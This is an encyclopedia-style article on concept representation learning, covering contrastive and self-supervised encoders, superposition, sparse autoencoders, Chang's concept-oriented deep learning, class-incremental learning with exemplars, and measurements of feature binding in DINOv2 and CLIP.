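# Concept representation learning: organising learned features by concept, instance and attribute

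## Features and how networks learn them from data

Concept representation learning organises the features a neural network has learned around concepts. A network trained on photographs turns each picture into numbers that represent properties such as the presence of a dog, the colour brown or poor light. These numbers usually don't show which properties belong to the same object, or which are kinds of thing and which are qualities. Concept representation learning attaches each property to a general kind (dog), a particular thing (this dog) or a quality (brown). Its advocates expect this to make networks easier for people to interpret and to help features carry over better to new tasks. Chang (2021), in *Concept Representation Learning with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued for learning such representations with a widely used training method that needs no labels, as part of a wider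 programme named concept-oriented deep learning.

### Representations and directions

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a table of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting every negative value to zero (ReLU). Each layer outputs one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers of fixed length. The vectors that a network computes from an input are its representation of that input. An encoder is a network built to produce representations for later use.

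A feature is a property of the input that one can read off the representation. In the simplest case, one does this by taking the dot product of the representation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a representation has three numbers, and the direction for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "brown" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a brown dog might produce the vector (2, 0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the dog direction is 2, and with the brown direction it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. A black dog might produce (2, 0, 0), which gives 2 for "dog" again and 0 for "brown". The brown direction combines the second and third entries, so no single entry represents brown by itself.

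Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the general form as a weighted sum:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here h is the representation, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that trained networks work this way. Part of the evidence comes from the vectors that networks assign to words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Another argument is that a layer begins by taking dot products, so it can extract a property from the previous layer in one step only if that property is stored as a direction.

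Features are harder to define than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network learned before any chemist discovered it. They provisionally defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron (one entry of a layer's output), and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

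### Training with labels and without

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained networks this way on 303 million images sorted into 18,000 classes. The labels name only the classes. Any features for fur, wheels or colour form during training because they help to lower the loss.

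Self-supervised training takes its target from the data itself. Contrastive learning is one family of self-supervised methods. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, a standard example of contrastive learning.

1. Take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each, for example by cropping or recolouring, which gives 2N pictures.
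2. Run every picture through the encoder, and then through a small extra network, to get a vector z.
3. For each picture, treat its twin as the positive example and the other 2(N − 1) pictures as negatives.
4. Adjust the weights so that the twins' vectors point in more similar directions and the vectors of unrelated pictures in less similar ones.

For a pair of twins i and j the loss, as *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* (2024) sets it out, is

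$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from poor ones. With a batch of two images there are one twin and two negatives. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss about 1.10. If the twin's similarity rises to 0.9 while the negatives stay at 0.1, with τ at 0.5, the fraction becomes about 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

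The choice of alterations influences which qualities an encoder represents. If the copies differ in colour, the encoder can lower the loss by ignoring colour, and "brown" may then be hard to find in its vectors.

OpenAI's CLIP applies the same loss to images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained over a billion false pairings. After training, anyone can classify a picture by writing out candidate labels, encoding them, and choosing the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Used this way, CLIP matched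 the original ResNet-50, a well-known supervised network, on ImageNet, the standard test with a thousand object classes. CLIP did so without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, however, and that was one motive for DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learns from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) ran two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", on different crops of the same image. They trained the student to match the teacher's output, rather than using negatives as SimCLR does. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. For a second part of the loss, they hid some regions of the image from the student and trained it to match the teacher's output there too.

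The features learned through such training depend heavily on the training images. Oquab and colleagues selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion by their similarity to existing curated collections. When they trained on 142 million unselected web images instead, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 83.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, fell from 73.9% to 59.4%. Such a representation is bottom-up, meaning that the data and the loss determine its features without anyone specifying a list of them.

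### One vector per patch and one for the image

DINOv2 and some versions of CLIP are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this design, which treats an image like a sentence. The network cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide yields HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches yields 256. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's vector with information from all the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of fur can therefore reflect that the fur belongs to a dog.

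The network also has one extra vector, called the class token or CLS token, that corresponds to no patch. It starts as a learned constant, gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and ends as a summary of the whole image. The full set of patch vectors is the dense representation. It covers every region of the image but doesn't group the patches into objects. If a dog covers forty patches, for example, nothing in the representation marks them as belonging to the same object.

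Contrastive methods commonly train only a summary of the image, either the CLS token or an average over patches. DINOv2's hidden-patch loss trains the patch vectors directly. Oquab and colleagues found that without this loss, a score for labelling every pixel by what it shows dropped from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy in classifying whole ImageNet pictures dropped by less than a point.

### Probes and transfer

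Researchers fit a probe to find out whether a representation contains a given property. They collect inputs for which they already know the property, compute the representations, and train a small model, often a single linear map, to predict the property from them. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout, so its outputs are called frozen features. Transfer means using a representation learned on one task or dataset for a different one. Fitting a probe on frozen features is the strictest common form of transfer, since the encoder cannot adapt to the new task. Fine-tuning is the looser form, because the encoder's weights change as well.

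With a linear probe on the CLS token and patch averages or similar frozen outputs, encoders trained without labels now do very well.

A linear probe on DINOv2 reaches 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and fine-tuning the entire network adds only two points. ImageNet is a weaker test of how well the features transfer than video is, because its images were among those used to guide the choice of training data. DINOv2 trained only on still pictures, yet a linear probe on its features from eight frames per clip recognises human actions in UCF-101, a standard video dataset, with 91.2% accuracy. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method to seven billion parameters and used one frozen encoder for detecting objects, labelling pixels and several other tasks, often outperforming systems built for a single task.

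A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network, but not that the network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that even networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable.

### More features than dimensions

In the three-number example, the directions for "dog" and "brown" are at right angles, so the value of one does not affect the reading of the other. Three dimensions have room for only three such directions, and a vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768, but the world has more properties than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap.

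Reading feature i with a dot product returns its own value plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. But if all three are active with equal strength, they cancel to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

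Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is less certain how closely large networks follow the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this.

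Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so inspecting them one at a time explains little. A linear probe can also miss a feature that is present. Suppose two features share one number, which one feature raises and the other lowers. The best linear readout accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, but a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer.

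### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs the name of a property in advance. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for feature directions without one. It is a small network, trained on the representations of a larger one, with two steps:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The first step encodes the representation h as a much longer list z, where U and b are learned weights and σ is a nonlinear step such as ReLU. The second rebuilds an approximation of h from z. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, each entry of z gives the amount of one dictionary item, and c is a constant offset. Training minimises

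$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a chosen constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most entries to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Without a constraint like these, a dictionary with many more items than dimensions could reconstruct h in infinitely many ways, and we would have little reason to expect any item to be meaningful.

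Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on a version of DINOv2 that represents each image as 261 vectors of 768 numbers. The SAE described each vector using only eight of the 32,000 items in its dictionary, and recovered more than 88% of the variance. Training does not name the items, so people or language models name them afterwards by looking at the images that activate each one.

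The dictionary is not a reliable inventory of what the network has learned. Fel and colleagues found that the items in their dictionary clustered more than the theory of nearly independent directions predicts, and they suggest that some features may be regions around typical examples instead of directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the usual measures of how interpretable SAE items are. The measures did not correlate with one another, or with a test of whether a language model could predict from an item's description where in an image it would be active. The SAE remains the most widely used tool for listing features without specifying them in advance, but a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that people can interpret those features.

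### Red, blue, square, circle

Even a perfect list of features would have no order. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical output of a sparse autoencoder as a large, unordered collection without clear connections between its members. "Dog", "brown" and "animal" may all appear in it as entries at the same level.

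A second gap appears when a picture contains more than one object. If the representation is a plain sum of feature directions, a red square beside a blue circle is represented by the sum of the directions for red, square, blue and circle. A blue square beside a red circle has the same four features, so its representation is the same vector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish a scene's feature code, which lists the properties present anywhere in it, from its object code, which lists the combinations that actually occur. The two pictures have different object codes but the same feature code, so no probe can tell them apart from the feature code alone.

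## The proposal to attach every feature to a concept, an instance or an attribute

Daniel T. Chang, a retired IBM employee, began a programme called concept-oriented deep learning to organise the features that networks learn. In *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning*, Chang (2018) complained that networks generally learn "a blob of ungrouped features" and proposed requiring every feature to belong to a concept, an instance or an attribute.

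Chang draws his reasons from the theory of teaching, which contrasts surface learning, in which a student memorises isolated facts, with deep learning, in which the student connects facts to general ideas and can use them in new situations. He likens a network's features to memorised facts. Because such facts don't transfer to new problems and conceptual understanding does, he concludes that networks need concepts. The comparison is weak because a feature is already general to some degree. A direction for fur responds to any number of animals, while a memorised fact such as the date of a battle concerns one event. DINOv2's frozen features also transferred from photographs to video without anyone grouping them. Chang still seems right on a narrower point, that an ordinary representation does not record what each feature is a feature of.

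### From labelled pixels to labelled features

Chang based his proposal on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image by what it shows. In a photograph of two dogs on a lawn, class segmentation labels all the dog pixels "dog" and the others "grass". Instance segmentation gives the two dogs separate labels, and part segmentation divides each dog into head, legs and tail. Chang proposed labelling features at the same levels and added a level for attributes.

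| Level | What the label records | Possible labels in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | the concept a feature belongs to | dog, grass |
| Instance | which instance of the concept | first dog, second dog |
| Attribute | which attribute of the concept | brown, four-legged |
| Component | which sub-concept | head, leg, tail |

He defines a concept representation as a concept, its instances and attributes, and all the features attached to any of these. It also includes the representations of any sub-concepts.

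The analogy with pixels is limited because a pixel has a place in the image, usually occupied by one object, while a feature that is a direction spreads over many entries of a vector. A single direction can also represent brown in dogs, tables and bread, so Chang's phrase "the concept that owns the feature" suits a dog's bark better than it suits brown. He doesn't specify whether the label goes on an entry, a direction or a whole vector, and he gives no loss for learning features at the four levels. Anyone building the network would have to settle these points first.

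### A graph mined from the web

In Chang's plan, relations such as "is a" join the concepts, instances and attributes into a concept graph. He wanted to link this graph to the much larger Microsoft Concept Graph and take the label names from it where possible.

Microsoft's graph grew out of Probase, a database compiled automatically. According to *Beyond Word Embeddings* (2018), its makers searched billions of web pages and Bing's search logs for word patterns like "animals such as dogs". *Utilizing Probase in Open Directory Project-based Text Classification* (2018) gives an example of an entry, which places "Galaxy Nexus" under "smartphone" and records how often the two occur together. Probase contains over 5.4 million concepts. *Conceptualization Topic Modeling* (2017) describes it as the first such database to give the link between an instance and a concept a probability instead of a yes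 or no. A companion tool takes a word or name and returns a ranked list of the concepts it may fall under.

Chang valued the graph because it allows inheritance. If every bulldog is a dog, whatever is true of all dogs is true of bulldogs, so a system that can place "bulldog" in the graph can look up that bulldogs have four legs without learning it from pictures. He advised training networks mainly on concepts of intermediate generality, such as dog, and leaving broader ones, such as animal, to the graph.

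But the graph may not reliably distinguish instances from concepts. *Beyond Word Embeddings* models it as a set of "is a" links in which every node is a concept. The Galaxy Nexus, an "entity" in the example above, was a phone model with many copies, so it is also a kind of thing.

### Two views of one representation

Chang claims that concept representations and concept-oriented features are two views of the same thing. The bottom-up view comes from taking each feature and asking what it belongs to, and the top-down view comes from taking a concept and collecting everything attached to it.

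Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, has an exact version of this claim. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, used it to train image classifiers. It begins with a table of which objects have which attributes. For a set of objects A, let A↑ be the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, let B↓ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) for which

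$$A^{\uparrow} = B \quad \text{and} \quad B^{\downarrow} = A$$

Suppose the table lists dogs, cats and tigers, all of which are animals and vertebrates, while only cats and tigers are feline. If we start from the attribute "feline", the objects that have it are cat and tiger, and the attributes these two share are animal, vertebrate and feline. If we start from the objects cat and tiger, we get the same set of objects and the same set of attributes, because cat and tiger share those three attributes and no other object in the table has all three.

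So the two views coincide if someone has the table. In Chang's scheme the labels supply it, so his claim is true by construction for a concept-organised representation. The claim gives no reason to think that a bottom-up representation already contains the same record, since its features may not match any column of a table that people would write down.

The mathematical version also uses the terms differently. Vemuri and colleagues use "object" to mean a whole class, such as cat, which leaves out individual cats. They include "animal" among the attributes, though Chang would call it a concept. Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of named properties, then predict the answer from those properties alone. Vemuri and colleagues point out that these so-called concepts are really attributes.

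### Learning from a few exemplars

Chang acknowledges that labelling features at four levels would take a lot of work. As an alternative, he proposes training on exemplars, which he defines as typical instances of a concept, along with altered copies of them. He adapts an earlier method, Exemplar-CNN, which takes random patches of images, makes many altered copies of each, and trains a network to tell which patch a copy came from. Chang would replace the random patches with typical instances, and he expects the resulting representations to be general and transferable.

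His list of suitable alterations includes changes of colour. These work against his own scheme because, as in contrastive learning, they can stop the encoder from representing attributes such as "brown".

Chang also wanted networks to add concepts over time. When a network that recognises dogs and cats then trains in the ordinary way on horses alone, it overwrites the weights it used for dogs and cats, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To address this, Chang borrowed the whole three-part procedure from *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016).

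**Choosing exemplars.** The system keeps a fixed number of images, K, and divides them equally among the classes it has met. It picks a class's exemplars one at a time, so that their average stays as close as possible to the average of the whole class. With φ(x) for the feature vector of image x and μ for the class average, the k-th exemplar is

$$p_k = \arg\min_{x} \left\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\varphi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \varphi(p_j)\Big) \right\|$$

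Suppose four dog photographs have the vectors (3, 3), (4, 3), (1, 2) and (4, 0), with an average of (3, 2). (This example omits iCaRL's step of rescaling all vectors to length one.) The first exemplar is (3, 3), the closest to the average at a distance of 1. To choose the second, the system averages each remaining photograph with the first. Adding (4, 3) or (1, 2) gives an average about 1.12 away from (3, 2), while adding (4, 0) gives (3.5, 1.5), only about 0.71 away. The system therefore picks (4, 0), the photograph furthest from the class average. Chang describes exemplars as typical instances, but the rule he adopts selects a set whose average is close to the class average, and individual members of that set can be quite unusual.

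When new classes arrive and the space for each class shrinks, the system deletes exemplars from the end of the list. In the example, it would drop (4, 0) first and keep (3, 3).

**Updating the network.** Before training on the new class, the system runs all the training images, new and stored, through the old network and records its outputs for the old classes. Suppose a photograph of a horse scores 0.3 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The targets for that photograph become 1 for "horse", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The classification loss covers the first target, and the distillation loss covers the other two. For an old class with recorded score q and new score g, the distillation loss is

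$$-\big(q \log g + (1-q)\log(1-g)\big)$$

If the dog score stays at 0.3, the loss is about 0.61. If the score drifts to 0.1, the loss rises to about 0.76, so training pushes the score back towards 0.3. The training set also includes the stored exemplars of dogs and cats. The system keeps them as images because stored vectors would be out of date as soon as the network changed.

To classify a new picture, the system averages the current vectors of each class's exemplars and picks the class with the nearest average. The dog average is (3.5, 1.5). If the cat average is (1, 4), a picture at (2, 2) lies about 1.58 from dog and 2.24 from cat, so the system labels it dog. The averages move whenever the network changes, whereas the weights of an ordinary output layer would need separate correction.

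Rebuffi and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding ten classes at a time and storing 2,000 images. Accuracy averaged 64.1% over the rounds. It fell to 59.3% when the network's own output layer classified the images instead of the nearest mean, and a version with distillation but no exemplars reached 44.4%. Computing the means from all the training images would have added only 0.4 points, so a few well-chosen images per class represent the rest well. The same network trained on all 100 classes at once reached 68.6%. This comparison somewhat favours iCaRL, since its average includes early rounds with few classes to tell apart.

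This is good evidence for a way of adding classes but much weaker evidence for concept-oriented deep learning, because iCaRL has labels only for classes. It doesn't separate one dog from another in a picture or attach any feature to "brown".

Later work still classifies by the nearest class mean but has less need for stored images. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, call this the de facto standard when classes arrive over time. They also argue that one mean represents a class poorly if its vectors form, say, a crescent, so they add several local centres. iCaRL needed stored images because its encoder kept changing. With a large pretrained encoder that stays frozen, a mean computed once remains valid. *TAP* (2026) works this way, using frozen CLIP encoders and no stored images, and had the best average accuracy over nine datasets among the methods compared.

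Attributes raise a further difficulty, because a system may discard relevant images before an attribute is named. In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is first given the attribute "webbed feet" when it learns about geese, after it has discarded its images of ducks. Such cases are common. On three datasets, an average of 35.7% of the images that a vision-language model matched to attributes introduced later came from earlier classes.

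They save a table of averages that records how the encoder's features vary with the image vectors of a model like CLIP. When a new attribute gets a name, they multiply the table by the text vector for that name and correct for how the encoder's features vary with one another. This gives exactly the linear predictor they would have got by fitting it to every past image. On a dataset of birds, the method recovered 48.5% of the matches among old images, the same share as keeping all the images. An earlier method recovered 23.0%. A system built on Chang's plan would need something similar, since he expects concepts and their attributes to accumulate over time.

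### The versions of 2021 and 2023

Chang revised the programme several times. A 2018 sequel with the same main title, *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning*, moved to generative models, which produce new examples and can represent uncertainty. Another 2018 paper, *Latent Variable Modeling for Generative Concept Representations and Deep Generative Models*, distinguished between attribute vectors and concept vectors, which are used to edit such a model's output at different levels.

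The 2021 version added contrastive learning, with exemplars as the input. Chang stressed that any labels would be used only after training, to identify the features and connect them to the concept graph. This takes less work than labelling during training, but it means that the loss alone determines how the features are sorted.

Chang thought the usual contrastive losses were unsuitable for concepts, and suggested training a network to judge whether two pictures show the same thing. Two altered copies of one exemplar count as "same", and two different exemplars as "different". His example of a different pair is an apple and some other fruit, but taken literally, the rule also applies to two exemplars of apple and would train the network to push them apart. The rule separates concepts cleanly only if each concept has a single exemplar.

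The same paper divided concept representations into an embodied level, made up of features learned from the senses, and a symbolic level, which is the concept graph and comes from language. Chang based this division on brain studies, including comparisons of sighted people with people blind from birth, which suggest that the brain also stores knowledge about how things look in a form derived from language. These studies give reason to think people use two formats, but they don't show that a network would benefit from them. In *Dual Embodied-Symbolic Concept Representations for Deep Learning* (2022), he turned the symbolic level into vectors too. One method trains the vectors so that a concept's vector plus a relation's vector lands near the vector of the related concept, as in "dog" plus "is a" giving roughly "animal".

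By 2023 Chang had come to see large language models as "excellent, though implicit" systems for learning concept representations. In *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning with Large Language Models* (Chang, 2023), he proposed extracting concepts and concept graphs from the models by asking for them. He tried this with Bard, then Google's chatbot, on the sentence "People drink Java at the Java conference in Java." Bard left out the island, and then the people, until Chang pointed out the omissions.

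Its sorting was also inconsistent. In one answer, Java was an entity with "a programming language", "a beverage" and "an island" as its attributes. In another, Java was a class and the programming language was an individual in that class.

Apart from such illustrations, these papers consist of argument and citation. Chang reports no experiments of his own in the 2018 proposal or the 2021, 2022 and 2023 versions, and the results he cites come from systems that others built for other purposes. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) credit him with formalising concept-oriented deep learning and use the name for a wider family of methods. People other than Chang developed most of the working methods they review.

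### Whether the division is fixed

The same trouble arises in simpler cases than Bard's answers, so a weak chatbot and an awkward sentence can't fully explain it. Red is an attribute of an apple. It is also a concept that includes crimson and scarlet, and the particular red of this apple is an instance of it. A graph can represent this with a single node for red, joined to "apple" by one relation and to "colour" by another. But then "concept", "instance" and "attribute" are roles a node plays in its relations rather than three types of node. A network's direction for red would need several labels, and the idea that each feature belongs to one concept would have to be abandoned.

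Huang and colleagues face the same problem in their work on binding, where they must distinguish objects from features. They note that "human" can be a feature in a scheme that also has "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", or an object in a scheme whose features are "mammal", "bipedal" and "vertebrate". They add that objects learned in one layer of a network may become features for the next. If so, the right label for a direction could depend on its layer.

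People who build concept graphs by hand have long had to make such choices. Protégé Wiki's *First ontology guide* uses wine as its example. For a factory that prints wine labels, white is a value of the property "colour", because the rules for labels are the same whatever the colour. For a system that matches wine with food, white wine should be a class, since it goes with different dishes. "Chilled" should stay a property in a restaurant's list of bottles, because a bottle can gain and lose it within an evening.

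The distinction between class and instance also depends on the application, because the manual treats instances as the most specific things an application has to represent. If the task is to pair wine with food, Sterling Vineyards Merlot is an instance. If each year's wine has its own properties, the vintage is the instance and Sterling Vineyards Merlot becomes a class. If a restaurant also wants an inventory, the individual bottles are instances.

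A rule that doesn't depend on the task can make the division look firmer. *Mapping the Concept Landscape* (2026) builds a graph for each captioned image and sorts the nodes into three types by part of speech, with adjectives and adverbs as the attributes. A program can apply this test to millions of captions. But a node's type then depends on the caption's wording, since "red" is an adjective in "a red car" and a noun in "a car painted in red".

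An individual object, such as a physical bottle or a particular dog, has no instances of its own, so no scheme can turn it into a general kind. Schemes differ in whether they include individual objects and in how they classify everything above that level. Whether something above it counts as a concept, an instance or an attribute seems to depend on the task and the vocabulary. This matters for Chang's programme because he wanted representations that would serve many tasks, and labels that suit the label factory would be wrong for the restaurant. It also means that nobody can measure how well a network's features divide into concepts, instances and attributes without first specifying which ones they mean.

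## What it means for features to be ungrouped, and how this is measured

Measuring how well a network groups its features requires a list of features and a list of objects. With both lists fixed, we can test one part of Chang's complaint by checking whether a representation records which properties belong to the same thing. If an object is a combination of a colour and a shape, the earlier picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same features as the picture of a blue square beside a red circle, but the two pictures have no objects in common.

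### The missing bit

Huang and colleagues write the feature code F and the object code O as lists of ones and zeros, with a one for everything present in the picture.

| Picture | F (red, blue, square, circle) | O (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

No two kinds of object may have exactly the same features, so O determines F. The table shows that the reverse is not true.

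The size of the gap can be expressed in bits. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the representation, and it equals log₂ n when there are n equally likely possibilities. H(O | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation Z. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the difference:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

If the two pictures are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. A plain sum of feature directions gives the same vector for both, so the vector doesn't help tell them apart. H(O | Z) is therefore also 1 bit, and the binding information is zero. This is true for any choice of directions and any number of dimensions.

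Pictures usually differ in their features too, and a representation can gain bits about the objects just by recording those differences. A second measure removes this contribution:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The left side is the information Z adds about the objects once the feature code is known. The two sides are equal because O determines F, so Z's information about the objects is its information about the features plus what it adds beyond them.

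Suppose we add copies of the first two pictures with green in place of red. With four equally likely pictures, H(O) is 2 bits. The feature code now has two possible values, one with red and one with green, so H(F) is 1 bit. The plain sum distinguishes the red pictures from the green ones but not the two arrangements, so it has 1 bit about the objects and 1 bit about the features, which leaves 0 bits beyond features. A representation that separated all four pictures would have 2 − 1 = 1 bit beyond features.

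### From human vision to neural networks

Psychologists studied the binding problem in people long before anyone measured it in vision transformers. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that human vision registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically across the whole scene, but needs focused attention to join them into objects. Without attention, people may see "illusory conjunctions", in which the colour of one object appears on another.

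In one experiment, people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so they needed both colour and shape to find it. Their search times were consistent with checking the letters one at a time, at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target was a blue letter or an S among the same letters, one feature was enough to find it, and each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argued that neural networks generalise poorly because they cannot flexibly combine information that is spread across the network. They divided the problem into separating the input into objects, keeping different objects' features apart in the representation, and using the objects to draw new inferences. The two pictures above illustrate the second part, which neuroscientists call the superposition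 catastrophe. (This differs from the "superposition" in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.) Greff and colleagues credit Frank Rosenblatt with pointing out a simple form of the catastrophe in 1961.

One remedy is to reserve a separate vector, or slot, for each object. Another, the tensor product, keeps everything in one representation but multiplies features together before adding. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). To represent a red square, multiply every entry of "red" by every entry of "square" and arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Do the same for the other object and add the grids. The two pictures give

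$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These grids differ, so they contain the missing bit. A single vector can therefore group features, provided that the network combines them suitably before adding them. However, with one entry for each value, eight colours and eight shapes need 64 entries as products, compared with 16 as separate features.

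### Eighteen shapes in one picture

To measure how much grouping a trained network provides, Huang and colleagues made a set of pictures called ColorShape, which combines eight colours and eight shapes, giving 64 kinds of object. For each picture they randomly chose six colours and six shapes, then 18 of the 36 possible combinations, with every chosen colour and shape appearing at least once. They placed the objects at random positions without overlap. Once the colours and shapes in a picture are known, about 8.06 billion selections of objects are still possible, so identifying the right one takes another 32.9 bits of information.

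They ran the pictures through DINOv2-Large and trained probes on its frozen output. For each of the 64 kinds of object, a probe estimated the probability that it was present, given the representation and whether each earlier kind in the list was present. The sum of the probes' prediction losses, in bits, estimates H(O | Z). A probe's average loss cannot be lower than the true uncertainty, so a poor probe underestimates the information about objects. A second set of probes estimated the information about features in the same way. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes absent from training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising those selections.

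Huang and colleagues tried three types of probe on the CLS token, the vector that summarises the whole image. The linear probe computed a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the quadratic probe also used products of pairs of entries. The third was a four-layer neural network. For the patch vectors, they used a probe that took a weighted average of the vectors and applied a quadratic readout to it.

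| Representation | Probe | Bits about objects | Bits beyond features | Share of the 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| CLS token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| CLS token | Four-layer network | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Weighted average, then quadratic | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

For the same picture, the network's patch vectors therefore contain nearly complete information about the objects, while its summary contains much less. When an object is present, the patch probe almost always gives the greatest weight to a patch that shows it. The probe can read colour and shape from that patch with little interference from the other 17 objects. Because the objects don't overlap, their positions already keep their features apart, which makes the task easier than it would be in a crowded photograph.

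Even the 42.4% may overstate how well the CLS token links colours to shapes. The feature code records whether red occurs but not how often, so a representation can gain bits "beyond features" by recording that four objects are red and three are square, without recording which red objects are square. These counts carry a lot of information in a picture with 18 objects. Of the 8.06 billion selections, 297,200 contain exactly three objects of every colour and every shape, and no other set of counts covers more selections. Exact counts therefore provide at least log₂(8.06 billion / 297,200), or 14.7 bits, which is more than the 13.9 bits measured with the four-layer probe.

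Tallies can't explain the result for the patch vectors. Even an exact tally would leave more than 10 of the 32.9 bits unknown on average, while the patch probe left only about 2.

Huang and colleagues ran further tests on a summary that joins the CLS token to the average of the patch vectors. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, they lowered the virtual camera so that the objects hid more of one another, and the share beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. On a smaller version of ColorShape, CLIP's share rose from 47.7% to 56.4% with higher-resolution input images. On photographs from Visual Genome, the shares for DINOv2 and CLIP were between 40% and 47%. The photograph results are less reliable because calculating the total uncertainty required assuming that objects occur independently, whereas in real photographs some objects, such as cars and roads, tend to appear together.

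### What the reader can compute

The table gives three different values for how much grouping the CLS token has, depending on the probe. Ordinary information theory would give only one, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom the pixels already contain everything. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can have more binding information than the picture, and that the amount never increases from one layer to the next.

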